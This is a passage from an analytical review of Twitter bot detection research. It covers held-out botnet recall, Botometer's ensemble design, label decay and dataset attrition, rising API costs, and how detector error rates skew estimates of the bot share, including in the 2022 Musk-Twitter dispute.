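3. Choose a target group, and test the detector on the target's share of the 30%.
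4. Remove the whole target group from the training data and train a second detector on the rest.
5. Test the second detector on the full target group.
6. Repeat everything 100 times for each target, with new random draws, and average the results.

The target group contains only bots, so accuracy on it is the same as recall. Averaged over 13 groups, it was 57.5% for detectors that were not trained on the target group. The paper gives 94.3% for detectors that were, but that figure may be accuracy on all accounts, humans included. It nearly equals that accuracy and hardly varies from group to group (93.9% to 95.2%). In another experiment in the same paper, the team measured recall as they added examples of the target group back to the training data. Average recall rose from 58% with no examples to 92% with 256, so a loss of about 35 points looks right.

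If anything, the 57.5% average is too high. Two of the 13 groups consist of bought followers. The larger combines accounts bought from three sellers, and the smaller contains only those from one of the three. Leaving out either group therefore left many of the same accounts in the training data. Recall on these two groups was 87% and 89%, and without them the average drops to 52%.

Recall also varied widely around the average. It was 98% on the unseen Bursty bots, which send a few tweets with dubious links and then stop tweeting permanently. On one group of social spambots it was 0.7%, so the detector classified almost all of them as human. (The paper is inconsistent about which group this was, but its size matches the Talnts promoters.) The next table shows how quickly recall recovered in the further experiment. Its starting values differ slightly from those in the main test because the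 experiment used a single random draw of accounts.

| Bot group | Recall with no examples (%) | With 8 | With 32 | With 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty bots | 97.4 | 97.4 | 98.6 | 99.8 |
| Accounts that another detector, DeBot, had flagged for synchronised tweeting | 86.7 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 92.9 |
| Rome retweeters | 64.9 | 79.8 | 89.4 | 95.9 |
| Gilani's hand-labelled bots with about 100,000 followers | 64.2 | 67.3 | 74.2 | 95.3 |
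| Star Wars bots, which tweet only quotations from the novels | 59.4 | 96.4 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Job advertisers | 4.0 | 85.3 | 96.6 | 99.5 |
| Link spammers from the yang-2013 collection | 1.7 | 10.5 | 49.4 | 81.6 |
| Talnts promoters | 0.8 | 72.0 | 94.9 | 98.3 |
| Average of all 13 groups | 58 | 75 | 83 | 92 |

Eight examples raised the detector's recall on the Talnts promoters from under 1% to 72%. This is encouraging for people who maintain detectors, but someone has to find those eight accounts and label them correctly. A few examples helped most with groups whose members are near copies of one another, such as the job advertisers and the Star Wars bots. Gilani's bots have little in common beyond automation and similar follower counts, and the detector needed hundreds of them to get above 90%.

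Echeverría and colleagues single out bots caught by honeypots as the group for which detection barely improved, from 80.0% to 84.3% with 256 examples. But the letters identifying the groups seem to have shifted by one place in the results, so the correct figures for honeypot bots may be 33.7% and 69.6%. Those figures would better fit the paper's remark that these bots were hard to classify. In either case, detection of honeypot bots remained below the average with 256 examples.

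All these figures cover only bots, so judging which detector is better also requires each one's false positive rate.

Torusdağ, Kutlu and Selçuk (2022), in *Evaluation of social bot detection models*, ran four published detectors on 20 public datasets. The detectors were accurate on the datasets from their original studies but much less accurate on others. Botometer performed best, but its makers had already used nearly all of those datasets, which may have given it an advantage.

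### Why detectors miss new bots more than they misjudge new humans

When Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues trained a random forest on one dataset and tested it on another, precision and recall both tended to fall, but recall fell further. Humans from the unfamiliar dataset mostly got low bot scores, as they should, but the bots often did too. In these datasets humans resembled one another more than bots did, so a bot unlike those in the training data was usually classified as human.

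The features that distinguish bots from people also differ by type of bot. Within cresci-2017, the most useful feature for detecting traditional spambots was their use of adjectives, because they constantly praise products. For social spambots it was the emotional tone of their tweets, and for fake followers it was the ratio of accounts followed to followers. A single random forest trained on all these types has to combine all these features, and the types with the most examples influence it most.

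Their remedy, which became the fourth version of Botometer, is an ensemble of specialised classifiers. One general forest is trained on all the bots and all the humans. Each specialist forest is trained on one class of bot (spammers, fake followers, self-declared bots, political bots and so on) and an equal number of humans drawn from all the datasets. Every forest then scores the account. The ensemble compares the specialists' scores with 1 − *s*₀, where *s*₀ is the general forest's score and 1 − *s*₀ is its confidence that the account is human. It selects the forest with the largest of these values and calibrates that forest's score (*s*₀ for the general forest) to produce the result.

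Suppose the general forest gives an account 0.3, so its confidence in "human" is 0.7. If the fake-follower specialist gives 0.8, it is more confident than the general forest, and the account scores 0.8. If no specialist goes above 0.6, the general forest is the most confident, and the account scores 0.3. Because one confident specialist can determine the score, the ensemble can detect a bot that resembles only one of the known classes.

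Over six test datasets, average recall rose from 42% with the previous version of Botometer to 84% with the ensemble. Precision rose from 52% to 64%, and F1 from 47% to 73%. The six tests were not independent, though. Two contained self-declared bots from botwiki, which were also in the training data. The team reports that the ensemble still beat the old version on both after they removed the botwiki accounts from training. One of those two also took its human accounts from a third dataset, which had only 27 bots.

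The ensemble's gain was much smaller when the team merged five of the datasets into one large test set without duplicates. Recall rose from 77% to 86%, precision stayed at 70%, and F1 rose from 73% to 77%. Given the numbers of bots and humans in that set, these figures imply that the share of humans wrongly flagged also rose, from about 35% to about 39%. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues warn that results depend so heavily on the choice of datasets that a selective tester could discredit almost any detector.

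The design's clearer advantage is in retraining. The team held out varol-2017, a varied set of hand-labelled accounts, then added it to the training data in batches of 50. The old Botometer had to retrain its whole forest each time, and the new examples had little effect among more than 67,000 old ones. The ensemble had to train only one more specialist, and its F1 on the new accounts rose faster.

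### Training a detector to ignore where an account came from

A more recent approach tries to remove the peculiarities of the datasets during training. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MGDIL*, took 15 datasets, trained on the 13 released from 2015 to 2019, and tested on TwiBot-20 and on a set of AI-run accounts called Fox-2023. They first turned every account into text. Profile fields became short statements, with missing ones marked as missing, and a language model summarised the account's posts by theme, sentiment, emotional tone, style and purpose. They then fine-tuned a small language model on these descriptions with three objectives at once:

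L = L_cls + 0.2 L_adv + 0.2 L_con

The first term is the ordinary error in telling bots from humans. The second uses an additional classifier that learns to predict, from the model's internal representation of an account, whether its dataset dates from 2015–2017, 2018 or 2019. Training reverses the correction that this classifier sends back to the model, so the representation changes to make the period harder to predict. The third term pulls together the representations of bots from different periods, does the same for humans, and pushes bots and humans apart. Ideally, the representation keeps only the features that distinguish bots from humans in every period, so the approach is called domain-invariant learning.

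The finished detector classified 79.8% of TwiBot-20 and 96.4% of Fox-2023 correctly. A random forest trained on profile data from the same 13 datasets got 60% and 25%. The 96.4% is less impressive than it looks, because labelling every account a bot would have scored 80% on the version of Fox-2023 that Qiao and colleagues used. The 79.8% is slightly below the 82% that Hays and colleagues got on TwiBot-20 by checking only whether Twitter had verified the account, although they chose that check using TwiBot-20's labels, which were not used to build the detector.

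It is hard to tell how much of the success comes from ignoring the period. When Qiao and colleagues removed the second and third terms, accuracy fell only to 77.1% on TwiBot-20 and 93.7% on Fox-2023. A separate baseline, which they describe as the same fine-tuning without those terms, should have scored about the same, but it averaged 75.9% on Fox-2023, with a standard deviation of 20 points over five runs.

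Training on old datasets and testing on the newest looks like a test of ageing, and for the bots in Fox-2023 it broadly is. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found these bots through tweets posted between October 2022 and April 2023, later than anything in the training data. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, but their recent behaviour was new.

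Yang and Menczer took 285 human accounts from each of four existing datasets, whose tweets date from years before ChatGPT. Three of those datasets were in Qiao and colleagues' training data. After Qiao and colleagues removed duplicates, 285 humans remained in the test, the same number that came from the fourth dataset, varol-2017. So the detector had to separate bots of 2023 from people recorded about seven years earlier, and any change in Twitter profiles or posts in between could have helped it. TwiBot-20 doesn't have this problem, since its bots and humans came from one crawl, but it is only about a year newer than the latest training data, and its accounts were also chosen and labelled differently.

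### A new kind of bot or a later date?

A detector can do worse on a new dataset because the accounts were chosen or labelled differently, as well as because bots have changed. *A Network Topology Approach to Bot Classification* (Cornelissen, Barnett and colleagues, 2018) noted that Botometer had a reported accuracy of 95% in April 2016 and only 48% on Gilani's hand-labelled accounts a year and a half later. If bot makers had learned to evade the tool, the paper said, it had "deteriorated at a surprisingly rapid pace". But the 95% came from accounts like those in Botometer's training data, whereas Gilani's team had gathered different accounts and counted CNN as a bot. Those differences could account for the drop even if no bot had changed its behaviour.

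Qiao and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they compared bots' posts in four datasets from 2015 to 2023. They found the recent bots less calm and more aggressive, and concluded that bots had changed considerably over time. But they had only one dataset for each period. The 2015 bots were bought followers, and the 2023 bots were one botnet that promoted cryptocurrency. Two such groups would probably have written differently even in the same year.

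There is better evidence that the kind of bot matters more than the date. In the held-out test, the three groups with the lowest recall were the Talnts promoters, the job advertisers and the link spammers. Accounts in the last two groups were created in 2009 on average, earlier than most of the bots the detector had trained on. The detector failed on these older bots because it had no examples like them. BotOrNot's training data came from honeypots that ran in 2009 and 2010, yet in tests published in 2017 it still caught 95% of the Amazon advertisers, while it missed most of the Rome retweeters.

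The Rome botnet also shows that a detector can get better at recognising the same bots over time. In the 2017 tests, BotOrNot caught 21% of them. A year later, Echeverría and colleagues ran the surviving accounts through the same detector, by then called Botometer, and 92% scored above 0.5, probably because the Botometer group had added these bots to its training data. Botometer gave fewer than 3% of the Bursty bots a score that high, although Echeverría's own detector recognised them more easily than any other group without training on any examples of them. Whether bots count as novel therefore depends on which bots the detector was trained on.

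In several of these tests, detectors were trained on earlier accounts and tested on later ones, as Varol and colleagues had done with the honeypot bots. In each case, the source of the accounts or the method of labelling changed along with the date. An easy control would be to run the test in reverse as well, training on the later dataset and testing on the earlier one. If a detector lost as much performance in that direction, the loss would be unlikely to come from newer bots being harder to recognise.

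Time still matters, because it gives operators the chance to launch new kinds of bot. If *n* is the share of today's bots that belong to kinds missing from the training data, then

recall today = (1 − *n*) × recall on familiar kinds + *n* × recall on new kinds.

In the relearning experiment, recall averaged 92% on familiar kinds of bot and 58% on new kinds. At those rates, a detector would catch 89% of today's bots if a tenth of them were of new kinds, and 75% if half were. Held-out tests estimate recall on new kinds. None of the studies here measured *n*, the share of bots that are of new kinds, and nothing suggests that it grows steadily. A detector's recall might barely change in a year when operators reuse old software, then fall sharply in the month when one of them launches a large botnet of an unfamiliar design. Familiar kinds can also change gradually, which would lower recall on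 them too.

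## How do the labels and the stored records go stale?

Even if bots never changed, a labelled dataset would still deteriorate, because the accounts in it change hands, fall silent or disappear.

### When a correct label becomes wrong

Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues came across label decay while comparing their ensemble with the older Botometer. The old version gave low bot scores, and the ensemble gave high ones, to 332 accounts labelled human, roughly 1% of the human labels in the training data. The team rechecked a random sample of 50 of these accounts and found that most of the labels were out of date. Some accounts had been inactive for years, some were now spreading spam, and others were controlled by third-party apps. Three quarters of the 332 came from caverlee-2011, and the team left that dataset out when it trained the public version of the ensemble.

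These figures don't measure how fast labels decay, because the team checked only accounts labelled human for which two detectors gave different results. It would have missed any outdated "human" label that matched both detectors' results, and any "bot" label that had become wrong. Caverlee-2011 also supplied more than half of the human accounts in the training data, so its share of the 332 is high but not extremely so. A detector that classifies an account as a bot when its owner abandoned it years ago is still wrong, even if "human" no longer describes the account very well.

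A "bot" label on a hijacked account can be true for only a few months. The researcher Golbeck had bought retweets for some deliberately dull tweets, and three and a half years later Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2021), in *Characterizing Retweet Bots*, examined the accounts that had delivered the retweets. Twitter had not suspended 862 of these accounts. Most appeared to have been hijacked from real people, and 33 owners had tweeted that they had been hacked. Nearly all the accounts were active between March and August 2017. On 25 August, 379 were still posting, and the next day only 17 were.

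Of the 862 accounts, 797 also appear in stock-2018, which labels 664 of them bots and 133 human. Those 664 make up 9% of the dataset's bots, and for most of their existence they were ordinary or silent accounts. Elmas and colleagues recommend that dataset publishers state which period of activity the annotators looked at. The Botometer team added stock-2018 to its training data in the same version that dropped caverlee-2011.

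Owners can also give an account a new identity and keep its followers. *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2020) describes an account called "Pen_Air" that became "Blacks4DTrump" and grew from 1,200 followers to 9,000. Eleven months later it deleted all its tweets and became "southlonestar2", supposedly an American with far-right views. The researchers trained a classifier on old profile snapshots, and it flagged about 106,000 accounts as possibly repurposed, which is not a count of confirmed cases.

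Labels based on a platform's decisions can go out of date too, because the platform may reverse those decisions. *I'll be back* (2021) rechecked 56,927 accounts that Twitter had suspended after they tweeted about India's 2019 general election, and found that Twitter had since restored 1,626 of them, or 3%. Restoring an account removes the reason for its label, though it doesn't prove that the account was genuine.

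### Old labels on new data

A label describes an account as it was when somebody judged it. Suppose annotators label an account human in 2011, and a spammer takes it over in 2015. If the dataset contains the profile and posts from 2011, the label still fits them, though a detector trained on them may be out of date because they show how people behaved in 2011. But if a researcher keeps the 2011 label and fetches the profile and posts again in 2019, the new record shows a spammer labelled "human".

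This probably happened with caverlee-2011. If the ensemble had scored those accounts on data from 2010, spam they posted years later could not have raised their scores. The team's copy of the dataset had also shrunk, which suggests somebody had fetched the accounts again. *False Information, Bots and Malicious Campaigns* (2023), a survey of the field, warns that most research treats a bot label as permanently valid, although re-fetched data may no longer match it.

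Re-fetched data can differ greatly from the original. Zubiaga (2017), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, collected over 147 million tweets about 30 events between 2012 and 2016 as they were posted, then fetched them again by ID in May 2016. Among the 2012 tweets still available, the account's follower count had changed in 99.5% of cases, with an average increase of almost 8,000. The profile description had changed in 75% and the username in 22%. Even for events in 2016, at most a few months old, follower counts had changed in 97% of cases.

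Twitter doesn't store an author's profile with each tweet. Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues (2022), in *This Sample seems to be good enough!*, explain that the API looks up the profile when the tweet is requested. Someone who asks for a tweet from 2012 therefore gets the old text with today's follower count, and many detectors rely on follower counts.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Let *a* be the share of accounts that a detector really classifies correctly and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. If the wrong labels are scattered at random, then

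measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

If 10% of labels are wrong, a detector that is right 80% of the time has a measured accuracy of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The first term covers accounts where the detector and the label are both right. The second covers accounts where both are wrong, which count as matches because there are only two possible answers.

Random errors like these lower the measured accuracy of every good detector but don't change the ranking. If 10% of the labels are wrong, two detectors whose real accuracies are ten points apart will measure eight points apart. If the label error rate *e* is known, the real accuracy can be calculated as *a* = (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

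Labelling errors that follow a pattern are more harmful than random ones, because a detector can learn the pattern. The table compares three detectors on a dataset with 10% wrong labels.

| Detector | Real accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the wrong labels | 80% | 74% |
| Always right | 100% | 90% |
| Reproduces every label, including the wrong ones | 90% | 100% |

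The detector that copies the mistakes scores ten points higher than the perfect one. No real detector copies every mistake, but label decay produces errors with a pattern that a detector can learn. Abandoned accounts resemble one another, so if a dataset labels many of them "bot", a detector can learn to treat inactivity as a sign of automation. The test accounts usually come from the same dataset and have the same faulty labels, so this mistake raises the detector's score.

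Elmas and colleagues think that training on hijacked accounts would have this effect, and they point out that Botometer tended to classify inactive accounts as bots. Dormant accounts in the older datasets might explain the false alarms that Gallwitz and Kreil found among party followers in May 2019, but the accounts in stock-2018 can't, because the version of Botometer then in use had not been trained on that dataset.

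### Which accounts and posts disappear

Twitter's terms let researchers publish tweet and account IDs, but only small quantities of the content. Anyone who wanted to use a published dataset had to fetch the content again, and could get only what was still public. In Zubiaga's study, 81.4% of the tweets and 80.0% of their authors were still available. For some of the oldest events the figure was below 70%. The surviving text was statistically similar to the original, which is reassuring for people who study what was said about an event. But Zubiaga's datasets were collections of tweets on a topic, so the study doesn't show how well collections of accounts survive.

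*The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (Elmas, 2023) found larger and more selective losses. Of about 3.5 million tweets drawn at random from 2020, 61% were still available in October 2021. For tweets about the iPhone, 70% were still available. For tweets about the QAnon conspiracy theory, only 15% were, because Twitter had suspended 70,000 accounts that promoted it. Across the datasets from 2019 onwards, suspensions caused 54% of the losses, deletions 34%, and accounts that had gone private 10%. The losses also left the random sample with slightly more Democratic authors, moving the average from 0.15 to −0.23 on a scale from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican).

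Elmas attributes the gap between the two studies partly to Zubiaga's choice of events, some of which were uncontroversial, and suggests that Twitter moderated less in those years. Pfeffer and colleagues give a more general estimate. They took archived tweet IDs covering five years, tried to fetch the tweets, and fitted a curve for those at least a month old:

share still available after *d* days = 0.46 + 0.40 × e^(−0.0017*d*).

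The curve gives 68% after one year, 58% after two and 48% after five. Elmas's random sample was about 15 months old on average. At that age the curve gives about 64%, close to the 61% that Elmas found.

For a bot dataset, it matters most whether bots and humans disappear at different rates. Shevtsov, Tzagkarakis and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Twitter Bots Based on an Explainable Machine Learning Framework*, labelled 4,569 bots and 7,267 humans who had tweeted about the 2020 US election. Six months later, 85% of the bots and 8% of the humans were gone. The comparison is partly circular, since the team had labelled 2,389 of the accounts as bots because Twitter had already suspended them. About 1,500 of the other 2,180 bots, or roughly 69%, must have disappeared, still far more than the 8% of humans.

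Because bot accounts become unavailable faster than human ones, a detector's accuracy can change even if the detector doesn't. Bots made up 23% of the accounts that could be fetched when Shevtsov and colleagues labelled them, and would have made up 9% six months later. The accuracy of a program that always answers "human" would have risen from 77% to 91%.

But bots do not always disappear faster. The next table compares the sizes of six datasets as listed by Yang and colleagues in 2019 and by Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues, from the same group, a year later. The 2019 sizes are close to the original counts, so not all of the loss happened between the two lists. The accounts in the pornbots set tweet links to pornographic sites.

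| Dataset | Bots, 2019 list | Bots, 2020 list | Share left | Humans, 2019 list | Humans, 2020 list | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| caverlee-2011 | 22,179 | 15,483 | 70% | 19,276 | 14,833 | 77% |
| varol-2017 | 826 | 733 | 89% | 1,747 | 1,495 | 86% |
| cresci-2017 | 10,894 | 7,049 | 65% | 3,474 | 2,764 | 80% |
| pornbots | 21,963 | 17,882 | 81% | 0 | 0 | – |
| vendor-purchased-2019 | 1,088 | 1,087 | 99.9% | 0 | 0 | – |
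| celebrity-2019 | 0 | 0 | – | 5,970 | 5,918 | 99% |

Two papers that report results on "cresci-2017" can therefore be using sets that differ by thousands of accounts. Hays and colleagues found that the original versions of caverlee-2011 and gilani-2017 had at least 35% more accounts than the copies in the Bot Repository, the Botometer group's public archive, and used the originals. They left out the two datasets shared only as IDs, including varol-2017, because too much time had passed to fetch the accounts again.

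### Why the remaining bots are harder to detect

Platforms suspend the bots they can recognise, so the bots left in a re-fetched dataset tend to be those that are hard to recognise. The purchased retweets illustrate this. By following the bought accounts to other tweets they had promoted, Elmas and colleagues identified a further 5,332 accounts that Twitter had suspended. Somebody had created 70% of these within four days in October 2013, which is an easy pattern to spot. The accounts that Twitter had left alone were mostly the hijacked ones, with real profiles and years of ordinary tweets. (The two groups were collected somewhat differently, so suspension may not account for the whole contrast.)

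This selection can lower a detector's score even if the detector and the bots stay the same. Suppose a dataset starts with 100 social spambots and 100 bots of older types, and a detector catches 30% of the social spambots and 90% of the older bots, for a recall of 60%. If Twitter suspends them at the rates that Cresci and colleagues found in 2017, 96 social spambots and 41 older bots remain, and recall on them is 48%. A researcher who fetched the dataset again and saw recall fall by 12 points could mistakenly conclude that bots had learned to evade detection.

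Sometimes an account outlasts the evidence for its label. Elmas identified 195,116 accounts that had pushed fake trends in Turkey, and 59% of them were still on Twitter. They had deleted the tweets they used to push the trends, which Elmas recovered from the Internet Archive's running 1% sample of Twitter. Anyone who fetches these accounts by ID will get their profiles and remaining tweets, but not the behaviour that identified them as bots.

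A complete archived copy would prevent most of these problems, because it keeps each label with the data it was based on. But Twitter's developer agreement, as Pfeffer and colleagues quote it, required anyone who stored tweets to delete whatever had since been deleted from the platform. If a research group complied, its private copy shrank along with the public one.

### Fields that vanished or changed meaning

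In 2018 the Botometer group added features based on time zones and languages. An account looked suspicious if, for example, its profile gave US Eastern time but most of its followers seemed to be in the Moscow time zone. Twitter later stopped supplying both fields. X's documentation for account data, *User object*, lists them as always empty, along with the location-tagging field. Without the time zone and language features, the third version of Botometer had 1,160 features instead of 1,209. An archived dataset may still contain the old fields, so a detector can learn from them and do well in cross-validation, even though the same fields are empty for live accounts.

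The "verified" field kept its name when its meaning changed, which is harder to notice than an empty field. The field used to show that Twitter had confirmed who an account belonged to. Once X began selling verification to subscribers, a bot's operator could buy the badge, which would defeat the one-question rule that worked well on TwiBot-20. In November 2023, X added a field for an account's subscription type, which may help separate the two kinds of badge in data collected since then.

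### Access since 2023

Twitter announced in February 2023 that it would end free access to its API, and a month later it introduced a basic plan at $100 a month, according to aggregoctt's *X is testing a pay-per-use pricing model for its API*, a repost of a news report. Botometer stopped scoring live accounts at that time. Its successor, Botometer X, opened a new service in June 2024. The service looks up scores calculated in advance from data collected before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API*, a notice from OSoMe, the Indiana University observatory that runs it. An account created since then has no score, and an older account that has changed hands still has its old one. The scores also come from BotometerLite, a lighter model than the ensemble, so the published tests of the ensemble don't show how accurate these scores are.

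Botometer can still score newer data if users supply it, according to Indiana University's catalogue entry *Botometer Pro Api*. Users have to get that data from X.

X has made this more expensive for small users. Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026) reports that in February 2026 X moved most remaining free-plan users to pay-per-use pricing with a one-time $10 voucher, and kept free access only for "for-good public utility apps". Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, quotes the new terms from April, which describe the self-serve option as meant for hobbyists, prototypes and small applications. X now advertises two levels of access, pay-per-use and Enterprise, and neither is a programme for researchers. Xpoz (2026), a company that sells an alternative to X's API, also lists only those two on a page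 updated in October. Academics therefore have to buy access like any other customer, except for any data the law obliges X to provide.

Reading a post cost about half a cent in August 2026, according to OpenTweet's *Is the X API free in 2026?* (2026). Xpoz reports that X has changed its read prices since then, so these estimates are rough. Fetching 200 posts from an account, as many as Varol and colleagues used for their features, would cost about a dollar. Doing this for the million accounts in TwiBot-22 would cost about a million dollars. In 2022, researchers with access to Twitter's Academic API could collect 10 million tweets a month, which would cost about $50,000 at the August 2026 price.

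## What does a stale detector do to estimates of how many accounts are bots?

Researchers often use detectors to count bots. A tracker is a project that scans a platform at intervals and reports what share of the accounts are bots or run by AI. It can't simply report the share that its detector flags, because that share includes humans flagged by mistake and omits bots that the detector misses.

### Correcting the count

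Let *p* be the true share of AI-run accounts, *r* the detector's recall and *q* its false positive rate. The detector flags a fraction *r* of the AI-run accounts and a fraction *q* of the humans, so

flagged share = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *q*.

Solving for *p* gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

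Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, 5% of them AI-run, and the detector has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. It flags 4,500 of the 5,000 AI-run accounts and 4,750 of the 95,000 humans, which is 9.25% of all accounts. Precision is only 49%, but correcting the flagged share for the detector's error rates gives the true share of AI-run accounts: (0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05.

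The tracker usually gets the two rates from a benchmark. Suppose operators launch new kinds of account and recall halves to 0.45, while the benchmark, which contains only older accounts, still gives 0.90. The detector now flags 7,000 accounts, with a precision of 32%. Using the old recall, the tracker calculates (0.07 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.024. It reports that AI-run accounts have fallen from 5% to 2.4% of the platform, although their number hasn't changed.

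A rising false positive rate pushes the estimate up. Suppose a tenth of the humans start posting chatbot-written text, and the detector flags 55% of these people. The false positive rate doubles to 0.10, and the tracker's estimate of the number of AI-run accounts more than doubles.

| What has changed | True share | Accounts flagged | Precision | Share the tracker reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 9,250 | 49% | 5.0% |
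| Recall falls to 0.45 | 5% | 7,000 | 32% | 2.4% |
| Recall falls to 0.45 and AI-run accounts double | 10% | 9,000 | 50% | 4.7% |
| False positive rate rises to 0.10 | 5% | 14,000 | 32% | 10.6% |
| Recall falls to 0.45 and false positive rate rises to 0.074 | 5% | 9,280 | 24% | 5.0% |

Falling recall can hide growth in the number of AI-run accounts. If these accounts double while recall halves, the tracker's estimate falls slightly. The two kinds of drift can also cancel out, so a steady estimate is no evidence that the detector still works.

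When bots are scarce, the false positive rate affects the estimate far more than recall does. At a true share of 5%, humans outnumber AI-run accounts 19 to 1, so a one-point change in the false positive rate shifts the estimate as much as a 19-point change in recall. Held-out-botnet tests measure only recall, so they don't reveal changes in the false positive rate.

### Politicians who scored as bots

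In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser measured how much Botometer's error rates vary. They chose accounts that are easy to classify. The humans were members of the German parliament and the US Congress, and the bots were 928 openly labelled ones, including those listed on botwiki, and 27 German-language ones. They added the hand-labelled accounts from varol-2017, for a total of 4,134, and requested a Botometer score for each account every day from March to June 2019.

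Botometer separated the 928 bots from the US politicians well, with an AUC of 0.93. When German politicians replaced the Americans, the AUC fell to 0.77. The bots were the same in both tests, so the difference comes entirely from the humans. Language may explain some of the drop, and so may Botometer's training data, if the Botometer group did use Congress accounts as examples of humans.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts so that bots made up 15%, an earlier estimate for Twitter. With all the accounts included and a threshold of 0.76, precision was 59% and recall was 20%. These figures imply that Botometer flagged about 5% of accounts, with a false positive rate of about 2.5%. About two in five flagged accounts were human, but Botometer missed so many bots that counting the flagged accounts would still have put the bot share at only about a third of its true value.

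With German politicians as the only humans, precision was about 24% and recall about 10%, which implies a false positive rate of about 5.6%. The correction formula is almost useless here because it divides by the small gap between recall and the false positive rate. Setting the false positive rate one point too low would give an estimated bot share of 31%, while setting it one point too high would give a negative share.

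Scores for the same accounts also changed over time. Over the three months, 27% of the openly labelled bots scored above the 0.76 threshold on at least one day and below it on another. So did 7.4% of the German politicians, but only 0.6% of the American ones. Some change is inevitable because each score depends on the account's latest tweets. These changes matter less for estimating the total number of bots than for listing suspected bots, since accounts that rise above the threshold can offset those that drop below it.

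In the paper by Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues, the Botometer team accepted that the version tested produced many false positives and false negatives, but thought the study might overstate the false positives. The study counted politicians' accounts as human, but media teams often run them with scheduling tools, so some could be partly automated. The team also objected that the study had overlooked suspended accounts, which may have made precision and recall look worse than they were.

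Rauchfleisch and Kaiser responded by checking all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76. One had linked her accounts so that her Facebook posts also appeared on Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive. Automation therefore explains very few of these false positives, even under Botometer's broad definition of a bot. The objection about suspensions is stronger for varol-2017, which had lost many accounts, than for the politicians and the openly labelled bots, whose accounts were nearly all still available.

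### One threshold, many answers

Keller and Klinger ran Botometer with a threshold of 0.76 on followers of seven German political parties and reported that 9.9% were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in May 2019 with the same threshold, Botometer flagged 51.8% of the accounts (270,572 of 521,991). If both figures were accurate, the share of bots would have risen fivefold in 20 months.

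They checked 109 flagged accounts from this sample and found no bots. With only 109 checked, up to about 3% of the flagged accounts, or some 7,000, could still be bots. Even then, false positives would make up nearly all of the 51.8% and nearly all of the apparent rise. The Botometer group had updated the detector in between, and Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) warn in *Botometer 101* that results from different versions are usually not comparable. Some followers may also have gone quiet after the election, which would have raised their scores.

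How a study selects accounts also changes the false positive rate. At the more common threshold of 0.5, Botometer flagged 67% of the party followers but only 3.8% of about five million accounts that had tweeted about vaccines. Gallwitz and Kreil attribute much of the gap to inactive accounts, which can follow a party but can't appear in a collection of recent tweets. If researchers tracking the share of bots switched from sampling followers to sampling posts, their estimate would therefore fall sharply even if the platform stayed the same.

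Cresci and colleagues suggest applying multiple models to confirm a detector's predictions. This can expose a problem, but it doesn't show which model is right. Botometer, another trained detector called Tweetbotornot, and a simple criterion for heavy automation gave very different results for the same 122,884 Twitter accounts, which had taken part in political debates in five Western democracies. If three methods give three different shares of bots, at least two must be wrong about whatever the study meant to count. Agreement would also be weak evidence if the detectors had learned from the same old datasets.

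Gallwitz and Kreil also have a theoretical objection to counting flagged accounts, which is that the method is circular. An ideal classifier calls an account a bot if

P(bot) × P(features | bot) > (1 − P(bot)) × P(features | human),

where P(bot) is the prevalence that the study is trying to measure. Lowering the threshold has the same effect as assuming that bots are more common, so researchers who expect many bots can easily find many. Botometer's "complete automation probability", a score designed to be read as a probability, assumed that 15% of accounts were bots. That figure came from Varol and colleagues, who had obtained it with an earlier version of Botometer.

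The objection is sound for raw counts. The correction formula avoids the circularity because lowering the threshold changes the flagged share, recall and the false positive rate together, and the corrected share stays the same. But this works only if the tracker has measured recall and the false positive rate at that threshold, on accounts from the population it is counting. Using rates from an old benchmark makes the estimate circular again.

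### How many bots were on Twitter in 2022?

In 2022, the share of Twitter accounts that were bots became an issue in the company's $44 billion sale. Twitter estimated that fewer than 5% of its users were false or spam accounts. Elon Musk, who had agreed to buy the company, tweeted that the deal was on hold until he had confirmation of that figure, and that the share could be "much" higher than 20%, according to DW. In a countersuit, Musk's lawyers said the share was 10% or more, based on a finding that 33% of "visible accounts" were false or spam, according to Silicon UK's *Expert Questions Musk Twitter Bot Figures Amidst Legal Battle*. A lawyer for Twitter told the court that two of Musk's own data scientists had estimated 5.3% and 11%, according to Reuters' *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims* (2022).

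The parties were partly counting different things. *How many bots are on Twitter?* (Yang and Menczer, 2022) points out that fake accounts, spammers and bots overlap but aren't the same. A bot that posts earthquake alerts is neither fake nor spam, so it would be included in a count of bots but not in Twitter's figure.

They also divided by different totals. Twitter's 5% was a share of "monetizable daily active" users, meaning accounts that logged in on a given day, whether or not they posted. There were 237.8 million of these in mid-2022, so 5% would be about 12 million accounts. If only half of the daily users posted, including all the false accounts, the same 12 million would make up 10% of the accounts that posted.

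Musk's team had used Botometer to get the 33% figure. Techdirt's *Creator Of Botometer Goes On Media Tour* quotes Kai-Cheng Yang, who maintained the tool, as saying that the figure "doesn't mean anything" because the countersuit didn't state a threshold for counting an account as a bot. Published studies have used thresholds from 0.43 to 0.8.

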